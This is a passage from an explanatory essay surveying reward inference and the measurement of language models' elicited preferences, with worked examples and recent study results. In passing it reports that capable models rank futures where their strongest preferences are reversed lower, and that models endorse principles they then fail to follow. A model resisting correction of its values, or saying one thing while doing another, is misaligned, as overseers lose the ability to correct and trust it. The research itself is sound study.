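However, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, suppose an agent manages a storeroom and decides each day whether to leave it empty or full. Its true reward is 1 for each day that ends with an empty storeroom and 0 otherwise, so it always leaves the room empty. Its discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.90. The observer could then infer the following reward function.

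| What happens that day | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| The storeroom stays empty | 1 | 1 |
| The agent fills it | 0 | 180 |
| It stays full | 0 | −20 |
| The agent empties it | 1 | −199 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, filling an empty storeroom and keeping it full is worth 180 − 20 × 9 = 0, while keeping it empty is worth 10. So the inferred reward explains the agent's behaviour perfectly. With the true factor of 0.89, filling it and keeping it full is worth about 18, and keeping it empty about 9. If the bakery gave the inferred reward to a new agent with this factor, that agent would fill the storeroom.

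The inferred reward is the true one plus potential shaping, with Φ = 200 for a full storeroom and 0 for an empty one. The shaping terms cancel only under the discount factor used to compute them. The mismatch of 0.01 leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for each day that ends with a full storeroom, which outweighs the true reward of 1. A smaller mismatch would need a larger Φ to leave the same remainder, and nothing in the agent's behaviour limits Φ.

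In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that if an observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function has no guarantee of an error below 0.5. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs lie near 0.5, which means that their rankings have little to do with each other. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct reward. The result matters in practice because, as they note, economists' estimates of how people discount the future already span a fairly large range.

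Small errors about the agent's policy can also mislead an observer. If β is 1, the fast mill is worth 5.00 and the slow mill 4.99, the agent chooses the fast mill 50.25% of the time. With the values swapped, it would do so 49.75% of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of orders to distinguish the two cases, and even a slight flaw in her behavioural model could outweigh the difference. An agent this close to indifferent loses little if somebody gets its preference backwards. But utilities have no natural unit, and a system built to maximise the inferred reward would act on the wrong ranking just as it would on the right one.

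These are worst-case results, and the storeroom example shows their weakness as well as their strength. Few people would accept a reward of −199 for emptying a room when a reward of 1 for each empty day fits equally well. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single troublesome pair of reward functions is enough to break their guarantee. They also acknowledge that an observer who considers only simple or sparse rewards might avoid such pairs, but that observer would need reason to believe the true reward is simple or sparse. I think the theorems rule out a guarantee but don't show how often a sensible method goes wrong.

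### What other agents add

For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. Whether agent B benefits from hoarding flour depends on what agent A does next, so an observer who misjudges A's likely response has the wrong transition probabilities for B, which is one of the two errors that no standard model is robust to.

The mill's fine shows how an agent's beliefs can make its goals hard to infer from its behaviour. With the fine, B gets 3 if both agents cooperate, 2 if it hoards alone, 1 if both hoard and 0 if only A hoards. If B thinks A will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to B and hoarding is worth 2p + (1 − p). B should therefore cooperate if p is above 1/2 and hoard if it is below. An observer who sees B hoard can conclude, as the designer did, that B ignores the fine, but B's hoarding is also consistent with taking the fine fully into account and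 expecting A to hoard.

Even an observer who knows what each agent expects may see only one of several equilibria. *Inverse game theory* is the search for payoffs that would make the observed strategies an equilibrium. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out that without restrictions, this search always has a useless answer. If every payoff is zero, no agent can gain by changing strategy, so any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

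Many reward functions can still explain the observed behaviour after the all-zero one is ruled out. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each hunter gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare and 0 if they choose differently. Both pairs of matching choices are equilibria. Suppose an observer sees only the hunters going after stag together. She can infer only that neither hunter would do better by switching to hare alone. This gives her two inequalities, which involve four of the game's eight payoffs (two for each of its four outcomes), so the other four can take any value.

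One set of payoffs that passes this test gives each hunter 2 for hunting stag together, 0 for choosing differently and −1 for hunting hare together. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Under the true payoffs, a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare should switch to hare. Both sets of payoffs fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to different predictions about what a hunter will do when a partner becomes unreliable, which is probably what she most wants to know.

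Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the inferred payoffs to fit all the equilibria of the true game. This would rule out many incorrect payoffs, but an observer rarely sees more than one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

### Reciprocity or altruism?

Expected retaliation creates another ambiguity, which the prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows precisely. Each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Suppose the two agents play repeatedly, and agent B uses a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until agent A defects once and then defecting forever.

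First suppose A is selfish, with a discount factor γ. If it always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − γ). If it defects, it gets 5 once and then at most 1 per round, for a total of at most 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ (multiplying both totals by 1 − γ), so γ must be at least 1/2. With γ = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting at most 14.

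Now let A be an altruist that adds a fraction w of its partner's payoff to its own. When B cooperates, cooperating gives A a utility of 3 + 3w and defecting gives it 5 + 0w, so A prefers to cooperate if w is above 2/3. With w = 0.8, its utilities are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5.4 | 4 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 1.8 |

This agent prefers to cooperate in every round, whatever its discount factor and with or without the threat of punishment. Against grim trigger, both it and the patient selfish agent cooperate in every round, so watching more rounds would not help an observer tell them apart.

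Pairing each agent with a partner that always cooperates immediately distinguishes the selfish agent from the altruist. The selfish agent defects because it gets 5 per round instead of 3 and the partner never punishes it. The altruist still cooperates because its utility is 5.4 instead of 5. A partner that always defects also distinguishes them, since the selfish agent defects to get 1 instead of 0, while the altruist cooperates for a utility of 4 instead of 1.8. A known final round with B also distinguishes them, because B has no later chance to punish defection.

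The test works only if A knows what kind of partner it faces. A selfish agent that wrongly expects an unconditional cooperator to retaliate will keep cooperating, and the tester will mistake it for an altruist. The tester therefore has to control what the agent believes as well as whom it meets.

Whether an agent cooperates out of altruism or self-interest matters most when circumstances change. A company might test its purchasing agent against partners that punish cheating, see perfect cooperation, and then release the agent among small suppliers that can't walk away. An altruistic agent will keep cooperating, but a selfish one will start to exploit the suppliers, even though its learned objective hasn't changed.

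### What multi-agent inference can recover

Much of the recent work replaces Nash equilibrium with *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent responds to the others noisily, according to a version of the Boltzmann formula. One reason, given by Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a Nash equilibrium assumes agents never take inferior actions, so methods based on it may work poorly when agents make mistakes. Their method uses a related form of noisy best response, and they report that the rewards it recovered in simulated tasks correlated highly with the true ones.

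Noise also carries information. An agent that always hunts stag reveals only that it prefers stag, while one that hunts stag 78% of the time also reveals by how much. In an example from Freihaut and Ramponi, the two stag hunters have the same payoffs but different levels of noise, with β = 0.5 for the first and β = 1 for the second. The first hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing stag when the other also does, and y what it loses by choosing stag when the other chooses hare. Running the Boltzmann formula backwards for each hunter gives two equations:

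0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5 ≈ 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11)/1 ≈ 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which matches the true game and excludes the false payoffs above. The observer can recover only these differences, not the four payoffs. She also needed to know both noise levels and that the hunters had the same payoffs. If the noise levels had been equal, the hunters would have chosen stag equally often and the two equations would have been identical.

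Freihaut and Ramponi rely on noise to ensure that there is only one equilibrium. This works here only because the hunters are noisy enough. If β were ten times higher for both, there would be a second equilibrium in which both almost always hunt hare.

For games in general, the result is less encouraging. An observer can infer from an agent's choices only the average reward of each action, weighted by how often its partner takes each of its own actions. Suppose B cooperates 80% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. A's average payoff is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 for cooperating and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for defecting. A would behave the same way in a game where cooperating always gave 2.4 and defecting always gave 4.2, whatever B did. If B then stopped cooperating, A's true advantage from defecting would fall from 1.8 to 1, but an observer who had inferred the other game would still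 predict 1.8.

Extra assumptions can make rewards identifiable from behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards are identifiable up to a constant in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if each reward is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. The prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition. It is not zero-sum, and A's payoff does not split into separate parts because B's cooperation raises A's payoff by 3 if A cooperates and by 4 if A defects.

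*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for inferring payoffs from behaviour in zero-sum games with known noise. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies yield m + n − 2 equations. With ten actions each, that makes 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, such as price and delivery time, which leaves only d weights to find. The weights are unique exactly when d of the equations are independent. In the ten-action game, d can be at most 18, and it may have to be smaller if the players' behaviour makes some equations redundant.

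When the rank condition fails, many sets of weights fit the observed behaviour, and Liao and colleagues' method returns a region of possible answers. As the number of observations N grows, the estimated region converges to the true one at a rate of about 1/√N, but the true region does not shrink to a point. Reporting the whole region is more honest than picking one answer. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that most multi-agent methods instead resolve the ambiguity by choosing a selection rule in advance or by adding assumptions about the agents.

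The assumption that the noise level is known is also strong. In the formula for a noisy best response, β and the payoffs appear only as a product, so an agent with doubled payoffs and half the β behaves identically. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses the problem of inferring rewards and rationality together. A wrong scale is harmless for one agent, but it can distort a sum or average of several agents' utilities, because an agent the observer believes is noisier will seem to have more at stake.

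Observing an agent with different partners gives more equations that constrain its rewards, just as pairing the selfish agent with an unconditional cooperator showed that it was selfish. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents that care about one another's rewards. Even if an observer knows how altruistic each agent is, each agent's own rewards remain hard to identify from a single group. If she sees each agent in two different groups, and a rank condition holds for every pair, she can recover the rewards up to a constant. In the best case, adding one agent and forming three groups is enough. An observer who can pay the agents can also vary the game, as a later section discusses.

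Some researchers settle for less than the exact reward function, which may be wiser. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader and a follower, and accepts any reward function that gives the follower approximately the same best responses as the true one. Such a function is enough to predict how the follower will react to a new policy from the leader.

Inferring utilities from real market data is also difficult because participants are rarely in perfect equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, report that one established family of methods is highly sensitive to noisy or inconsistent observations. They instead choose utilities that minimise the total amount the players could have gained by each changing its own strategy. In simulated competition between firms, this method stayed accurate where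 the older ones produced degenerate estimates. Goktas and colleagues' method predicted real prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting technique. Accurate price forecasts don't show that the inferred payoffs were the traders' true ones, since many different payoffs can imply similar prices.

### Which assumptions fail for language models?

Language models fit almost none of these assumptions well, starting with the idea that noise depends on what is at stake. In the Boltzmann formula, two options with equal utilities are equally likely, whatever their order on the page. The small Qwen model in Mishra and colleagues' experiment breaks this rule because it learned to favour option A. When the harmful option came first, the model chose it 84% of the time. With β = 1, and if the other 16% of choices were honest, this implies that harm's utility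 exceeded honesty's by ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. When the harmful option came second, the model never chose it, which implies an unlimited preference for honesty, so no single pair of utilities fits both results.

The observer could treat the order of the options as part of the state, but then she faces a harder problem, because the theorems assume that she knows which state the agent is in. A language model responds to its entire prompt, including the wording, its assigned role and any hint that it is being tested. It may behave differently under two prompts that describe the same game, and the observer has no list of which differences change its behaviour.

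The discount factor is no easier to determine. A purchasing agent may lose its memory at the end of each conversation or keep notes for months, and nothing in its training ensures that it discounts later rewards by a fixed factor. The discount factor determines whether a selfish agent cooperates with a partner that retaliates, and even a small error in it removes the guarantee on the inferred reward.

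It is also doubtful that the agents are in equilibrium. Equilibrium requires each agent to respond correctly, apart from noise, to how the others actually behave, and two models from different companies interacting for the first time have had no chance to learn this about each other. The standard methods also assume that agents at equilibrium randomise independently, but copies of the same model that read the same message may share a quirk and make the same mistake. Most interactions between such agents are also not zero-sum, so the cleanest identification results don't cover them.

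Language models are in one respect much easier to study than people. A researcher can copy a model, erase its memory and run it thousands of times from the same starting point against a retaliator, an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector. With an open model, she can also read the probability of each possible next word directly instead of estimating it from samples. She can therefore easily provide the varied partners that the theory requires, but these experiments do not provide the behavioural model, and the ambiguity between R and −R remains however many times she runs them.

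## Do the utilities measured in language models predict what they do?

An observer who infers an agent's goals from its work sees only the choices that the work happens to present. With a language model, she can also describe two outcomes and ask the model to pick one. After repeating this for thousands of pairs, she can fit a utility function to the answers. A preference measured this way is an *elicited preference*. Some researchers have concluded from such measurements that language models have value systems of their own. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide mixed evidence on whether the same utilities also predict what a model does when it writes a report or shares a resource with another agent.

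### From forced choices to a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version of the method. Each prompt describes two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and the model must answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. The researchers repeat each question, swap the order of the options, and record how often the model picks each outcome.

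Swapping the order of the outcomes keeps a habit like the one Mishra and colleagues' training produced from looking like a preference for whichever outcome came first. A model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent.

To turn these frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, as if the language model drew a slightly different utility every time it considered the outcome. The probability that it prefers x to y is then

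P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose on-time flour has a mean utility of 1.0 and late flour 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap of 0.8 is then 1.13 times the combined standard deviation of 0.71, and the model picks on-time flour 87% of the time. If both standard deviations were 1, it would do so only 71% of the time. The Boltzmann formula has a single noise level for all options, whereas here each outcome has its own.

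With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random sample of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, fit the utilities, and then focus on rarely compared pairs whose estimated utilities are close. If the model's choices were random or circular, no set of mean utilities would predict them well, so a good fit is evidence that the answers reflect a single ranking.

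### The case that the values are real

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. The more capable a model was, as measured by the multi-subject exam MMLU, the better a utility function fitted its choices. The rate of circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) also fell, to below 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random.

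A model could get this far by reproducing a ranking it had absorbed from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do more than this, and part of their evidence is how models value gambles. If a model has utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, its utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing should lie halfway between its utilities for the two outcomes. More capable models came closer to this, and the correlation between exam score and error was −0.91. They also came closer when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

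Another experiment tested whether models value some states as means to others. In one of its 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of a promotion if he works hard for it and a 20% chance if he doesn't. In larger models, the utilities of the two starting points were more consistent with the chances of reaching each ending. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, the pattern disappeared.

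Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from the internal activations of three Llama models. The predictors did little better than chance in the smallest model, but in the one with 70 billion parameters they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to its choices. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

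The utilities were also stable when the prompts changed superficially. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings across seven languages, and also when the prompts contained typing errors, used different labels for the options, or followed long stretches of unrelated software logs.

This is reasonable evidence that the rankings are more than noise, but weaker evidence that they guide what the model does, because even in the museum question the model only has to name something. It doesn't have to give anything up or do any work to get the outcome it prefers.

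### Unintended values and exchange rates

The content of the utilities attracted more attention than their structure. To compare how much a model values different lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked it about varying numbers of people and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which their utilities are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist's. It also valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright.

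Probably no developer intended these values, but the exchange rates are more credible as evidence of a bias's direction than of its size. If two groups have curves with a = 1 and their b values differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10. If a is 0.5, the same gap gives a rate of about 100. A modest difference in utility can thus produce an enormous ratio when the curves are shallow. Mazeika and colleagues calculated one rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ for the well-being of named individuals, although they had asked only about amounts between roughly a tenth of a year and ten years of healthy life.

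Other results bear on how a model would behave over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. A fixed discount factor, which the standard models in inverse reinforcement learning assume, fitted its choices poorly. More capable models also gave lower utilities to futures in which somebody had reversed the models' strongest preferences. More reassuringly, they tended to rank outcomes lower if an AI would gain power through force. Mazeika and colleagues also found that capable models' utilities resembled one another, and they retrained one small model's utilities, both of which later sections discuss.

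### Does more of a good thing stay better?

A harder test of a fitted utility function is whether it extends to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varied the feature that made each one desirable. Each outcome became a "ladder" of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. In one ladder, a person feels happy for ten minutes in every version, but the intensity ranges from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of their life.

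Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised 35 of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a real improvement, leaving 100 ladders. The researchers then compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements and asked each question 20 times, which came to about 420,000 questions per model. As the statements on a ladder improve, a coherent model should become more likely to choose them, or at least no less likely.

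When models compared two steps on the same seven-step scale, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared the steps with unrelated statements, their likelihood of choosing the step rose or stayed level across the whole scale in only 59.5% of cases. In an example from an online summary of *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator's life. It became less likely to choose the person when their happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it went from matching their best moments to exceeding them.

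| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The percentages give the share of curves without a dip. Letting a model reason before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate large ones may make the small ones more coherent, which would obscure the effect of size.

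A curve fails the test if it has a single small dip, even if the model only goes from choosing a statement 90% of the time to 85%. Such a dip does not create a circular preference, because the model still usually chooses both versions over the alternative. Ajayi and colleagues report that models mostly chose decisively, with rates near 0 or 1, so many of the dips probably do reverse the majority choice. The test would also pass a model that chose the alligator every time, however happy the person. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the fewest dips of any model, since its curves were notably flat and it also showed the fewest statistically reliable trends.

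The utilities still have some predictive value. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the language model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the fitted model assigned the first a higher probability about 92% of the time. This fell to 66% after the researchers shuffled the rungs. The general direction of a model's preferences is therefore fairly predictable, but the order of similar outcomes often isn't, which is another reason to distrust precise exchange rates.

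Ajayi and colleagues also found far fewer dips in questions about life and species than in questions about religion or personal freedom. They suggest this is because models reproduce real disagreement in their training text. That explanation is plausible, but the set contains only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

### General principles and particular choices

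Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 questions about general principles and paired each with several concrete scenarios. For example, after agreeing that language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations, a model would have to fill in the pronoun in a sentence about a nurse or an engineer.

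Gu and colleagues estimated how often a model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases of the general question, and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The average gap between the two frequencies was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always endorsed a principle and followed it in 63% of scenarios would have a gap of 0.37. On one question about financial risk, GPT-4.1 endorsed one principle every time and acted on the opposite one every time, a gap of 1. Its average gap was largest for questions about reciprocity, at 0.62, compared with 0.29 for Gemini. GPT-4.1's unpredictability on these questions is worrying because repeated dealings between agents depend heavily on reciprocity.

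Some of the gap arises because the general questions and their matching scenarios are not equivalent. One general question asks whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner. The matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks which of two women he likes. A model could correctly describe what most people do and still make a different choice for Peter. Another general question asks about sacrificing one person to save five, but in the matching scenario a car must hit two people to save five. A person could coherently accept the first trade and reject the second.

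Gu and colleagues also warn against putting the general question and the scenarios in the same conversation, because a model often keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. A developer who asks an agent about its principles just before it acts may therefore change the behaviour she wants to predict.

### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

If a model's utilities were goals in the ordinary sense, the model should try harder when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

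The researchers first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to measure each model's utilities in four domains. Three concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every combination of model and domain, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

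Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

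Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. A rate of 50% would mean no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A null result might mean only that the models could not write better or that the judges could not notice an improvement. To check, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt while keeping the tasks and judging procedure the same.

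| First entry | Second entry | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to perform well | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the model to do well produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Incident reports were about 66 words longer on average and proposed more concrete actions, and translations became more fluent. The judges tended to favour longer texts, so some of the gain may come from length. After correcting for the number of text features they checked, Zhou and Ackerman found no statistically significant difference in any of them between entries for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes.

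The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that an outcome a model picks in forced choices will also work as an incentive. A designer could not expect better translations from these models by promising to fund their favourite cause. The interval still leaves room for a small effect, with an upper limit of 58.3% for grant abstracts.

The null result is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences at all. In three of the four domains, both prompts included a promise to save lives, so the model had a good reason to write well either way. A person who would rather help one country than another might work equally hard on both applications. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Developers generally want a translator that does good work whatever the customer plans to do with the proceeds, so some of the indifference could be an intended result of training.

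The result for harmful outcomes, however, shows that a promised consequence can affect quality, at least when developers train models to avoid it. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the comparison, and the remaining entries were still worse. The lower quality could come from a milder form of the trained reluctance that produces refusals, which would not require the model to weigh outcomes against one another.

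Elicited preferences may matter more when the model's output is itself a choice. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A purchasing agent mostly makes choices, so it could favour one country's mills over another's even if the promise of helping those mills would not make it write a better letter.

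### Inferring preferences from play

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines how other agents affect a model's choices. It compares preferences elicited by one-off questions with preferences inferred from play in social dilemmas. Its *Preference-Behavior Model* jointly estimates what an agent values and how imperfectly it acts on those values.

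The first part is a utility function:

U = (m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE) / 10

X is the agent's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e give the importance of money, equality and the environment, and satisfy m + |q| + e = 1. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. Altruism, a, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. It ranges from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that cares only about its partner.

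The second part has five parameters. Two of them are the Boltzmann formula's β and a discount factor. A repetition bias b makes the agent more or less likely to repeat its last move. With probability ω the agent looks only one step ahead, and with probability ε it picks at random from the 11 possible moves. The probability of a move is then

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) × P(looking ahead) + ω × P(one step)] + ε/11

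Suppose an agent would contribute four tokens with probability 0.5 if it looked ahead and 0.1 if it did not. With ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, it contributes four tokens with probability 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.009, or about 0.37. A Bayesian procedure starts from the assumption that the agent plans fairly well, then finds which combinations of weights and parameters make the observed moves probable.

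Abels and colleagues used three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In the Public Goods Game, contributing a token lowers a player's own payoff but raises its partner's by more. In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution is too small. In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, both players draw on a stock that can collapse. The model's partner was always a script, and the prompt told the model the script's rule, so the researchers did not have to guess what the model expected its partner to do.

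The researchers tested three models with 27 to 31 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) on 500 scenarios per game. They repeated 100 of these scenarios ten times to measure how much each model's choices varied. They elicited the models' preferences with 15 instruments, ten established in research on people and five new. In most of them, the model has to divide money between itself and somebody else or trade money against an environmental benefit.

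Without instructions about what to value, the models looked much more generous in the one-off questions than in the games. Their answers to the questions implied that all three gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings (an altruism of roughly 0.5), but the estimate was close to 0 in every game. The environmental weight was also high in the questions and much lower in the games.

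Suppose that each token contributed in a Public Goods Game costs the agent 0.6 and gives its partner 0.8. If the agent values only money, contributing a token is worth −0.6(1 − a) + 0.8a to it, before the division by 10. With a = 0.5 this is 0.1, so the agent should contribute. With a = 0 it is −0.6, so the agent should keep everything. If the agent's answers to questions imply a = 0.5 but it acts on a = 0, an observer who relied on those answers would wrongly expect it to contribute.

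Poor planning can't explain the whole gap. Abels and colleagues compared predictions with behaviour in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted from their answers to the questions. This didn't always hurt the partner, because in the Collective-Risk Dilemma a selfish player may contribute to avoid a loss that would hit both players.

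### Instructed priorities and inferred ones

People who delegate to an agent usually tell it what they care about, so Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas. Each described a set of priorities in words, such as caring only about the environment or caring equally about money and equality. For 23 of them, the researchers had target weights to compare with the inferred ones. The remaining persona cared about nothing. The target and inferred weights correlated well, at 0.92 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.89 in the Public Goods Game, 0.87 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma and 0.83 in the one-off questions. However, the averages show that the models did not fully follow some of the instructions.

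| Priority | Target | Inferred from games | Inferred from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Equality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The models' play mostly reflected extreme instructions but not finer ones. Models told to give money a weight of one third played almost the same, on average, as models told to give it one half. Personas meant to care only about the environment had an average inferred weight on it of 0.76, but this varied widely between games, with 0.99 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.88 in the Public Goods Game and 0.42 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma. The low weight in the last game may partly be a measurement problem, because restraint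 there can serve both the environment and the agent's own earnings, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

Estimation error alone does not explain the departures from the instructions. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to some scenarios and used it to predict the moves in others. Letting the weights differ from their targets improved the predictions in every game, even when the comparison model could also adjust its five behavioural parameters. Leaving out the behavioural parameters and assuming near-perfect planning made the predictions worse.

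Preferences inferred in one game also helped predict play in another. Weights inferred from different games generally correlated with each other about as well as with the instructions, and sometimes better. The elicited weights matched play less closely, particularly for money and the environment. Abels and colleagues then applied a complete model fitted in one game to another without adjustment. In most cases, it predicted moves at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the persona's intended priorities. The exceptions were Qwen's play in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, and Muse's play in the Public Goods Game when predicted from the Common-Pool Resource dilemma. Fits from the Collective-Risk Dilemma transferred best, perhaps because that game shares features with both others.

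This transfer is the best evidence so far that something like a learned objective carries over between strategic situations, but it has limits. Abels and colleagues transferred the behavioural parameters along with the preferences, so habits such as repeating the last move may account for some of the success. They acknowledge that estimating the two together does not guarantee a unique way of separating them. All three games also share a format, with tokens, a partner and a stated environmental effect, while the one-off questions look different. Each persona and game had only one wording, and the partners were scripts that stated their rules. If the model had to guess a partner's intentions, wrong guesses could again look like selfishness or generosity.

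### Which measurement for which purpose?

An auditor looking for values that nobody intended can reasonably start with forced choices. They take little effort to run, cover hundreds of outcomes, and can expose a bias that direct questions would miss. If the model will mainly be used to recommend or choose, the auditor should take a large bias seriously, then test for it in realistic decisions like those the model will face. Before relying on the utility of an outcome that was not in the original set, she should vary the outcome step by step, as Ajayi and colleagues did.

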